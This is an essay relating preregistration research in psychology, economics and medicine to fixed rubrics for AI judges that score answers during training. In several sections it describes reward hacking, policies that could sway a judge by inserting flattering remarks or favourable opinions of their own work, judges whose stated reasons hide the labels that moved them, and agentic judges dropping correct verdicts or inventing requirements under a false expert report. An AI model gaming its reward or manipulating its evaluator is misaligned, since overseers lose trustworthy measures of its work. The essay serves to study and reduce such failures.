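# What preregistration research teaches about evaluation criteria fixed in advance for AI training

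## Choosing the criteria after seeing the results

Preregistration is the practice of depositing a time-stamped plan for a study, covering its hypotheses, methods or analysis, before seeing the data. It exists because scientists who choose an analysis after seeing their results can find support for almost any claim, often without noticing that they have done anything wrong. Developers of AI language models face a similar choice when they improve a model by having it answer questions and rewarding the better answers. The scorer is often a second language model, called an AI judge, which can either mark answers against criteria written in advance or read the answers first and then decide what makes one better than another. Research on how scientists behave with and without a plan gives some idea of what to expect from each approach, to the extent that the two situations are alike.

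### How often chance produces a finding

Many studies in psychology, medicine and economics rely on significance tests. The researcher starts from a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment makes no difference, and computes a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis were true. Ronald Fisher developed the idea in the 1920s while studying variation in crops (Gelman and Loken, 2014, *The Statistical Crisis in Science*), and meant it to protect researchers from mistaking noise for truth. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A researcher who runs one such test on a treatment that does nothing will get a significant result 5% of the time. Readers of a significant result think they are accepting this 5% risk of a false positive.

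The 5% holds for a single test. Suppose a researcher runs $k$ independent tests and there is nothing to find in any of them. Each has a 95% chance of correctly coming out empty, so all of them come out empty with probability $0.95^k$, and the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^k.$$

For five tests that is about 23%, and for ten about 40%. With fourteen, a false positive is more likely than not.

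Few scientists run fourteen unrelated tests and report only the lucky one, but they do make many small decisions about when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which groups to compare and which background variables to control for. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. They looked at roughly 30 articles on reaction times to see how researchers had treated responses that came too fast to be genuine. Some dropped responses under 100 milliseconds, others those under 150, 200 or 300, and others the fastest 2.5%. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives the better result. Using such choices to reach significance, knowingly or not, is called p-hacking.

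Simmons and colleagues then generated 15,000 samples of random numbers containing no effect, each starting with 20 observations per condition. They counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a significant result.

| Choice left open | Samples with a false positive at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5), tested separately and averaged | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per condition if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
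| Controlling for gender, or its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, with the option of dropping one | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

These tests overlap, which lowers the false-positive rate slightly. Two measures and their average make three tests, which would give a false positive 14% of the time if they were independent; the simulated figure is 9.5%. Even with the overlap, the four choices together raise the rate as much as about 18 independent tests would, by the formula above. Simmons and colleagues suspect that even this is conservative, since real studies offer more than four choices. A researcher who starts with ten observations per condition, retests after each new one, and stops at significance or at 50 gets a false positive 22% of the time, even though this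 habit looks especially innocent. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at interim results.

The researchers also did this with real people. Undergraduates who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than undergraduates who had heard a different song (p = 0.040). Every number was true, but the short version of the report left out a third song, ten other survey questions, fourteen of the 34 participants, and the fact that the experimenters had checked the results after every ten people or so. It included the control for the age of each participant's father but omitted the p-value without that control, which was 0.33.

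### Bias without a search

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem behind p-hacking can affect researchers who aren't cheating and ran only one analysis. They wrote $T(y;\phi)$ for a test computed on data $y$, where $\phi$ stands for all the choices about exclusions, controls and comparisons. A preregistered researcher fixes $\phi$ before seeing $y$. A researcher on a fishing expedition computes the test for many values of $\phi$ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken believe most researchers compute only one test, $T(y;\phi(y))$, but would have computed a different one if the data had come out differently.

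Choosing a test after seeing the data can raise the false-positive rate even if the researcher runs only one test. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher has equally good data on men and on women. The average difference between treated and untreated people is larger among the women, so the researcher thinks of a sensible reason why women should respond more and tests only them. The larger difference is significant whenever either one is, so at a 5% significance threshold the false-positive rate is $1 - 0.95^2$, or just under 10%. The p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, such as testing the men if they had shown the larger difference.

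Gelman and Loken's own cases come from published psychology. One paper reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Its two authors replied to criticism that they had set out to test exactly one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But the hypothesis didn't specify which shades count as red, how old the women could be, or which days count as fertile. The paper compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days. Another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. Researchers using either rule would have thought they were following standard practice.

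Researchers could concede that their analysis would have been different with different data, and still argue that they ought to report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this argument, but answer that while the finding may stand as an observation, its p-value no longer means what a p-value is supposed to mean. They add that forking paths matter most where effects are small and measurements are noisy, and much less where real differences are large.

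In the 2014 article, Gelman and Loken retell a case that shows how far a significant result can mislead even careful people. Three psychologists found a strong link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with the analysis fixed beforehand. If the effect was as large as first estimated, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59.

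Researchers can change their hypotheses to fit the data as easily as they can change their analyses. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, used the term "hypothesizing after the results are known" for presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as though it had come first. Kerr suspected that the practice does more harm than good but treated the question as open. Rubin (2022) defended the practice in *The Costs of HARKing*, arguing that Kerr's twelve potential costs are either misconceived or not supported by enough evidence.

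### What a plan binds

Preregistration is meant to fix $\phi$ while $y$ is still unknown, but how much it fixes depends on what the researchers write down. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, distinguished two practices that people often confuse. Registering a prediction makes a theory publicly falsifiable, while registering an analysis plan controls the rate of false positives. A researcher who registers only the prediction that fertile women will wear more red can still decide which shades count as red, which ages to include and which days count as fertile after seeing the data.

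A pre-analysis plan closes more of that gap because it states in detail which hypotheses the researchers will test and how. *Pre-analysis plans*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre for randomized trials in development economics, distinguishes such a plan from registration. Registration in the economists' trial registry covers the main outcomes, the design and the sample size. A pre-analysis plan is optional and can also specify the regression, the subgroups and how each outcome will be measured. Writing a detailed one can take two to four weeks. Economists disagree about whether the plan should be binding. J-PAL relays one prominent group's advice to treat it more as a historical record of the researchers' first intentions than as a commitment.

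In either form, a researcher can still depart from the plan. Any difference between the plan and what the researcher did or reported is a deviation, and the plan works only if someone notices deviations. It also constrains only the steps it specifies. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes a demanding standard for the ideal plan, which should describe every step from hypothesis to final report, allow only one reading of each step, and rule out any further steps.

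A Registered Report adds a commitment from the journal. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the process. Authors send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before doing the research, while reviewers can still ask for changes. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the protocol and interpret the evidence fairly. Reviewers later check the finished article against the protocol, but may not reopen the debate about the methods. Authors can still add analyses they thought of later if they label them as such. This process targets the motive for choosing criteria after seeing the results as well as the opportunity, because publication no longer depends on a significant result. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*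 (Pick, Takola and colleagues) finds mixed evidence that preregistration works and much clearer evidence that Registered Reports do.

### A judge that hands out reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to many questions. Each answer receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code, but not an essay or medical advice. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that no single objective number can represent the value of a generated text. People can rate such answers, but collecting human ratings is hard to scale, so developers turned to models that assess quality. Some train a dedicated scoring model on human preferences, while others prompt a general language model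 to act as the judge.

A judge is judging freely if the prompt asks only which answer is better or for a mark out of ten. The alternative is to use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. The reward grows with the weight of the criteria met. A fixed rubric is written before the answers and stays the same throughout training.

Training pushes the policy towards a higher reward, whatever produces that reward, and a higher reward does not always mean more of the quality the developers wanted. Raising the reward without improving the answers, or while making them worse, is called reward hacking. Gehrmann describes an early case in which researchers rewarded text-generating models for sharing words with a reference text, and the models produced disfluent strings that scored very well. Scores that compared meanings instead of words reduced the problem considerably.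 The general worry, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose a judge with no rubric compares two answers to a user who asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One answer gives a method in three lines. The other fills a page, with separate advice for wool and synthetics and a warning about bleach. The judge can prefer the short answer because someone standing over a wet stain needs brevity, the long one because the wrong method ruins a wool carpet, or either one for its tone. Each verdict has a good reason behind it. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the pair of answers is $y$, the weights on brevity, completeness and tone are $\phi$, and the judge computes $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the weights depend on the answers. The weights may be different on the next question, and no single verdict will look wrong. A rubric that gives three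 points for a method safe on wool and one point for staying under a hundred words fixes the weights before either answer exists. Those weights may still be bad, just as a preregistered analysis can be.

The parallel is incomplete, though. Simmons and colleagues traced p-hacking to ambiguity about the right choice combined with a desire for a significant result. The judge plainly faces the ambiguity, but it has no professional stake in the result. If its weights shifted without a pattern, the errors would largely cancel out over thousands of questions, so the ambiguity leads to bias only if something pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

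Experiments on AI data analysts suggest that a short statement of belief can shift the results they report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents' instructions differed only in a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration. No agent was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models, ten in each of ten rounds, and then chose one to report. The average estimates of the two groups differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 between pro- and anti-immigration researchers in an earlier study of 42 human teams. A smaller gap appeared even when the experimenters shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes.

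Miao and colleagues used the agents' full logs to trace where the gap came from. The two camps got nearly identical results in the first round. The difference grew as the agents responded to those results, and grew again when each chose its final model. Given similar negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent recorded a consistent finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed the estimate to differences between countries and added controls. The final analyses showed very little of this. Across this and three other questions, 86% of them passed an AI review for major errors, with no significant difference between the camps, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 in a sample of 40. Similar gaps remained when the quantity every agent had to estimate was fixed in advance, which fits the warning that a plan constrains only the choices it specifies. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*,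 Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) likewise found that changing an AI analyst's persona or underlying model shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that had passed a check of their methods.

The agents were analysing data, and each was given a hundred attempts over ten rounds. A judge that scores an answer in one pass has far fewer chances to drift, and the agents' near-agreement in round one might even be evidence in favour of such a judge. We can more safely apply to judges the finding that a mild leaning can steer a series of defensible choices, and that reading the final justification will not expose it. A judge's leaning could come from its own training, for instance as a preference for long or confident answers. Gelman and Loken's limit probably applies too. A judge free to choose its criteria has little room for error when one answer is plainly wrong, so that freedom matters most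 when the answers are close.

Fixing the rubric deals with the judge's freedom but leaves a second source of error, because the policy writes the answers being judged. An honest scientist searches among analyses of fixed data, whereas training with a fixed rubric $\phi$ searches over the answers $y$. This search can also produce false positives. If a judge applying the rubric wrongly credits a bad answer 5% of the time, independently for each answer, the chance that at least one of ten bad answers gets undeserved credit is again 40%. Training then makes answers like that one more common. This has little effect in the long run if the judge's errors are random. But if the judge makes the same error regularly, such as ticking "explains when to see a doctor" for any answer containing the word "doctor", every round pushes the policy in the same direction and it learns to include the word.

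A second model may not catch the first one's mistakes. Gehrmann had several language models answer one fixed yes-or-no question, whether a source article supports a given summary. Two of the strongest models of the time agreed with each other on 89% of cases, while human raters agreed on 73%, but both models did worse than a smaller model trained for the task. Gehrmann thinks the two were relying on similar features in the text. If so, when one model wrongly accepts an answer, there is a good chance another will too.

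With a free judge, both errors can occur together and may reinforce each other, since a policy could learn to write answers that influence which criteria the judge chooses, for example by opening with a remark that a busy reader will want a short answer. The two errors still need different tests. Having the judge score the same answers several times, in a different order or beside different rivals, gives an idea of how much its criteria drift. This test would miss a policy that exploits a consistent flaw in the judge, because the judge would make the same mistake every time. To catch such a policy, developers have to compare the reward with an assessment that played no part in the training, and watch for the point where the reward keeps rising but the other score does not.

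## Hiring panels and AI judges that settle their criteria late

Much like an AI judge without a rubric, people who assess job applicants decide how much each qualification should count as well as whether the applicant has it. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, tested how evaluators use that freedom. Evaluators read about an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise with little formal education, or well educated with little experience on the street. Some read about a man named Michael, and others read the same description with the name Michelle. The evaluators then rated the applicant and how much each quality matters in a police chief.

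The evaluators preferred the man, but they didn't think he was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same description. Instead, they tended to treat whichever credentials he had as the ones a police chief needs, and they didn't do the same for the woman. Each evaluator made only one judgement, so this is a case of the bias Gelman and Loken described, which can arise without a search.

In Uhlmann and Cohen's last experiment, discrimination disappeared among evaluators who committed to their criteria before learning whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Of the experiments on people, this one comes closest to writing a rubric before reading the answers.

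The first experiments used small samples, and a much larger replication failed to find the original bias. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reported the replication in 2020 in *Creative destruction in science*. They combined materials from the first of the 2005 experiments with materials from a 2007 follow-up, in which people discriminated more after the experimenters had made them feel objective. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman for police chief, by 0.128 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on which criteria the evaluators endorsed. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women.

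The replication weakens the evidence for the bias that committing to criteria in advance was supposed to correct, but it doesn't test whether commitment works. Tierney and colleagues added a threat or a boost to the evaluators' self-image, and they describe no group that fixed its criteria first. Such a group would have taught them little anyway, because the evaluators showed no preference for men that commitment could remove.

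Evaluators who considered themselves highly objective did endorse criteria that favoured the woman, the reverse of the 2005 pattern. Tierney and colleagues suspect that many participants now recognise an experiment about sexism and overcorrect. If so, the bias has changed direction, but the criteria are still flexible. The finding is weak evidence, though, because it is one of many correlations the study examined.

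### Choosing a method before seeing its result

An experiment about child care provides better evidence for commitment. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) asked parents and people who expected to become parents to evaluate two supposed scientific studies comparing home care with day care. One study assigned children to a type of care at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned the results.

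Participants who hadn't committed themselves rejected the method of a study that contradicted their beliefs about child care. Among those who had, prior beliefs no longer predicted evaluations. Ebersole found that committed participants also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. The sample was large, Ebersole had preregistered the prediction about commitment, and Tierney and colleagues reproduced the result when they reanalysed the data.

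The reanalysis also bears on whether findings about scientists apply to AI judges, which have no professional stake in their verdicts. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but had chosen day care, or planned to, and so had reason to hope they were wrong. An earlier, smaller experiment had found that people in this position favour evidence for what they hope is true. In Ebersole's data, their beliefs predicted their evaluations, but their hopes did not. Parents who had already made the choice were no more biased than people who only expected to make it. An evaluator with no stake in the result may therefore still bend a standard if it expects a particular result, as an AI judge can.

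As Tierney and colleagues point out, letting expectations affect one's standards is arguably compatible with rational updating. Someone with good reason to think that home care is better should be a little suspicious of a study that finds the opposite, including its method. Committing to a method in advance prevents this inference as well as the bias, so it is less worthwhile when the expectation is reliable than when it is poorly founded.

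### Labels that change the verdict

Experimenters can give an AI judge an expectation by adding a sentence to its prompt. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added an invented label for each text, such as a date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. Then they swapped the labels and asked the judge again.

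OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled with the newer date and 42% of the time when it was labeled with the older one. At least 30% of its verdicts must therefore have changed with the labels, and possibly more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. Attributing one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source shifted its choices by 18 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sensitive to dates, at 16 points, but its choices between stories shifted by 22 points depending on which story was labeled as written by a human and which by a language model. Both judges also wrote a short reason for every choice. These reasons cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness, and none mentioned a label.

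*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The largest shift was 74 points, when the open-weight model Qwen3 235B compared stories by "educated" and "uneducated" authors. Gender labels never made a difference of more than 6 points, and neither gender nor ethnicity labels had a consistent effect.

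Some of these judges mentioned the labels, but not in a way that would help anyone detect the bias. The table gives the results for four of them on the factual questions. A shift is the difference, in percentage points, made by swapping the labels. Positive numbers favour the newer date or the author labelled as Black.

| Judge | Shift from dates | Reasons that mention the date | Shift from ethnicity | Reasons that mention ethnicity |
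|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | −1 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | −3 | 46% |

Someone who read only the judges' stated reasons would suspect Qwen3 of a racial bias that barely appears in its verdicts, and would find nothing wrong with GPT-4o or Llama. Gemma and Qwen3 often cited the date as a factor, but their verdicts were about as sensitive to it as those of the judges that never cited it.

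Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was 18 points on factual questions and 23 points on stories, and the judges mentioned the label in 10% of their reasons on factual questions but only 2% on stories. This fits Gelman and Loken's view that freedom of choice does the most damage where real differences are hard to see. Dates are an exception, because five of the six judges were more sensitive to them on factual questions. That may be partly reasonable, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date and a judge that can't check the facts could use the date as a clue. A story doesn't go out of date in the same way. So a shift isn't always an error, but a list of reasons that leaves out the date is misleading either way. The six judges are old models by late 2026 standards, and the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

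### When the judge can check for itself

If judges rely on labels because they can't verify anything, giving them tools to check the work should help. Some developers now use agentic judges, which can run code, query databases and open files to check whether another AI system has completed a task. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges on about 980 completed tasks each, including database changes, file management, web research and software repairs.

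Each judge first assessed every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. Brown and colleagues then added a sentence to the judge's instructions saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The judge assessed the task three more times with the same tools. Automatic tests had established whether each task was complete, so the researchers could count how many correct verdicts the false report overturned.

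| Judge | Correct verdicts at first | Overturned by a false report | Accuracy before | Accuracy after these reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the report and the least accurate with it. The results also varied widely by type of task. Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 3% of its correct verdicts on software repairs, while Qwen3 reversed 36 of 47 on one set of database tasks. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts. Some of those reversals could be ordinary inconsistency, since the majority verdict from three runs will sometimes change on a second attempt, but that can't explain why the expert's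 report overturned about three times as many.

Brown and colleagues had three other models classify the judges' harmful reversals. They attributed 75% of Opus 4.7's and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's to reaching the right conclusion and then abandoning it. In one such case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the rows, checked the required fields and concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success, but still failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The two open-weight judges more often stopped looking too early or made up evidence.

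Other cases look much more like the police chief experiment. One task required three distinct, non-empty macros, which are stored sequences of editing commands. The judge gave the work full marks when it didn't have the expert's report. When it did, it confirmed that the macros were distinct and non-empty, but it also required them to be "meaningful", which was not part of the task, and marked the agent down for failing that requirement.

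A rubric written in advance should at least stop a judge from inventing requirements, but it won't necessarily stop the judge from changing what a requirement means. In a research task about films, the rubric required a link to a cast page. The agent had named the page and cited it in a footnote, without pasting the address into the text. A judge applied the same rubric in six runs, three of which included a report that the work was incomplete. It rejected the footnote in all three runs with the report and accepted it as a link in the three without. The criterion stayed fixed, but the word "link" was open to interpretation, as "red" was in the fertility study, and the judge read it more strictly after seeing a report that pointed to a failing verdict.

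The two Claude models reversed their verdicts somewhat more often on tasks where they took more steps, with correlations of just over 0.2, while the correlations for the open-weight judges were negative. The extra steps didn't necessarily cause the Claude models' reversals, because difficult tasks may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt.

On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure also overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. In web research the rates were 53% and 14%. Perhaps judges can more easily find another requirement that good work fails to meet than explain away one that bad work has plainly missed. Software repairs were the exception, at 21% and 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' own passing tests made it hard to talk a judge out of approving the repairs.

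### How to word an instruction to a judge

A false expert report is an extreme case, but developers routinely put milder hints into a judge's prompt. Brown and colleagues mention notes from an earlier reviewer, labels from a cheaper first check, and rubrics that anticipate a particular failure. Earlier work they review also found anchoring, in which judges move their scores towards a reference score they have seen.

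Brown and colleagues tested which hints do the most harm. They gave Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, a failed task and a list of seven or nine possible errors, and asked which ones the agent had made. They then gave the judge a hint naming the errors it had not picked, and measured how many of these it added. The judge added 65% when told that an expert had found them, and 22% when told that an expert had flagged them and they needed verifying. In a separate comparison of sources, it added 80% when the claim was attributed to a domain expert and 38% when it was attributed to another AI judge. Confident wording had about three times the effect of "possibly".

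These results come from one judge, but they suggest a precaution for anyone writing a rubric. "Check whether the answer states the maximum dose" is probably safer than "The answer omits the maximum dose", because the second version includes the expected finding.

Brown and colleagues also tried to protect Sonnet 4.6 from the false report. Without protection, the report overturned 18% of the judge's correct verdicts in these trials. Adding one line, which told the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion, reduced this to 5%. A checklist reduced it only to 16%. The checklist required the judge to work out the criteria for success, cite a specific piece of evidence for each, and pass the work only if every criterion had such support.

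This result may not apply to fixed rubrics, because the judge wrote its own checklist after reading the expert's verdict. The experiment shows that spelling out criteria isn't enough if the judge already knows which verdict is expected. In Ebersole's experiment, participants chose their standard before they knew the result. An equivalent test for an AI judge would have the criteria written in a separate step, with no access to the answers or to anyone's opinion of them, and then measure how far a false report still moves the verdict.

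The one-line warning also reduced the share of Sonnet 4.6's wrong original verdicts that were corrected by a report pointing the other way, from 30% to 12%. Across the four judges, about a third of such corrections came from a useful check that the judge had skipped the first time, while in 29% of cases the judge simply accepted a report that happened to be right. When reports pointed in both directions, the corrections roughly offset the errors the reports caused for Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy stayed at about 75%, but Opus 4.7's accuracy still fell from 76% to 62%. Ignoring other people's opinions entirely is therefore not ideal for a judge that sometimes needs them. During training, though, a policy could exploit a judge that considers such opinions by putting favourable opinions of its own work into its answers.

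### Judging work that has no answer key

Automatic tests can settle whether an agent copied 200 records, but not whether a research proposal is promising. AI judges have done poorly on that second kind of question even without a misleading report. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

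With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in nineteen runs out of twenty. The top score is at the edge of that range, and it is more likely to be lucky because it was the best of several models' scores. The safest reading is that these models had little or no ability to predict the experts' preferences. Better criteria might help, but someone would have to write them, and the human figure suggests that people who know the field often disagree about which proposal is better.

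### Criteria that people find by reading

The evidence so far mostly favours settling criteria early. The best argument for settling them late is that people often can't say what they want from an answer until they have read some bad ones. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) built a tool that helps developers write criteria for a language model's outputs and check those criteria against their own grades. The nine practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade the outputs, but changed those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that people can't fully determine such criteria before they have judged any outputs. The models in the study are long out of date, but the finding concerns the people doing the grading.

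The practitioners' criteria drifted in two ways. Sometimes the practitioners added a criterion after seeing a new kind of failure, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing one to fit what the model tended to produce. Adding a criterion can reflect a real discovery, such as noticing that an accurate summary may still reveal someone's private address. Reinterpretation is more worrying because it resembles what the evaluators did for Michael, which was to adjust the standard to fit what the candidate had to offer.

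Szymanski and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, examined the same process by collecting criteria before and after people saw a model's outputs. They recommend involving domain experts early. A difference between the two lists doesn't show which one is better, though. Suppose a dietitian reads a meal plan that ignores a nut allergy and adds the criterion "asks about allergies". The criterion could matter for every patient, and the dietitian could have forgotten to write it down. Adding "does not suggest almonds" instead would be what statisticians call overfitting, because the criterion mostly describes one bad answer and a judge applying it to other patients will penalise good meal plans.

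To tell learning from overfitting, developers can score fresh outputs with both lists and see which scores come closer to the judgement of experts who have seen neither list. The psychologists who studied political extremism used a new sample in much the same way. Developers can also get some of the benefit of both approaches by reading a trial batch of answers, revising the rubric, and freezing it before they score anything else. This works best when later answers resemble the trial batch. During training, the policy keeps changing, so its answers gradually become less like that batch, and some failures may appear only after the rubric is frozen.

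## Registered trials in medicine and economics

Medicine and economics have both tried fixing criteria in advance on a large scale. In each field, the commitment began as a short entry in a public register, and detailed plans came later, if at all. Their experience gives some idea of how detailed a commitment must be to make a difference, and how much its effect depends on somebody checking it afterwards.

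### Heart trials before and after registration

A medical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital, so a useless drug has many chances to look effective. Investigators who register a trial therefore name a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. They record it in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the United States created under a 1997 law.

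*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Investigators had registered all the trials published from 2000 onwards before publication, but none of those published earlier.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
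|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this wide about once in 2,000 tries. The best clue to the cause is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 trials could have counted as successes, depending on whether the two real successes are among the 12. That is 48% to 56%, almost the same as before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin make a similar argument, but it concerns what investigators could have done. Nobody knows how many of the 17 earlier successes depended on an outcome chosen late. Seven of the 30 earlier articles didn't name a primary outcome.

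Several rival explanations for the drop in favorable results fit the data badly. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so a shift toward comparing drugs with effective treatments poorly explains the drop. Industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more favorable results. More precise trials should also have detected more benefits.

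Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary cardiac care kept improving, so a new treatment had less to add, and Kaplan and Irvin accept this as a possible cause. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones, and it may have preferred questions whose answers were in doubt.

Late choice of outcomes may not explain all of the decline. Of the 24 earlier trials that reported total deaths, five found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. Investigators can redefine a "major cardiovascular event" much more easily than death, so part of the decline may come from treatments in the later trials that added less benefit. The numbers are too small to be conclusive (p = 0.29), and investigators in six of the earlier trials did not report total deaths.

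Kaplan and Irvin describe registration as strongly associated with the decline, but in their sample registration and publication date divide the trials identically, so no statistical adjustment can separate the two. They don't claim to have shown a cause. Twelve of the 25 later trials had also received their first funding before the 1997 law, so their investigators must have registered them partway through. That was still early enough to bind the choice of outcome if nobody had seen the results, but registration can't have shaped the original designs.

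### Switched outcomes and the journals' replies

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared the reported outcomes with those the investigators had named in advance. It took the planned outcomes from the trial's protocol, its full written plan, if a version from before the trial began was publicly available, and otherwise from the register entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows authors to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change, and *COMPare* counted any declared change as correct.

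Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that breached the guideline. Authors left out 45% of the secondary outcomes they had promised and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. In 13 trials, at least one primary outcome was missing from the article altogether.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
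|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |

The percentages for the last two journals rest on nine and four primary outcomes, so they say little about either journal's usual standard.

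These counts don't measure how often a change made a treatment look better. A 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, which Goldacre and colleagues summarise, gives some evidence on that. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies also checked the effect on statistical significance, and switching favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher, since they often couldn't see every outcome the investigators had measured.

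The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the ones it accepted, by which time many readers would already have read the original article. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT" and that they lacked the space for every outcome. Yet the journal's articles included about three undeclared new outcomes each. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccurate register entries were more a problem for the people who run the registers.

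The editors of *Annals* made a more serious objection, writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a planned outcome can turn out to be poor and investigators learn things during a trial. This argument for settling criteria late is a good reason to permit changes, but it doesn't justify leaving them undisclosed. Across the five journals, authors declared only 14% of their new outcomes as new.

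Editors also disputed the team's accuracy. The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave journalists reviews alleging a total of nine errors in two of the team's letters. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all nine. In one case, the editors had confused a test in the fourth week of a twelve-week hepatitis C treatment with a test due four weeks after treatment ended. The team knew of two mistakes it had made among 756 discrepancies. It was judging its own work, but it had posted every coding sheet online, where the trial authors and editors had good reason to look for errors.

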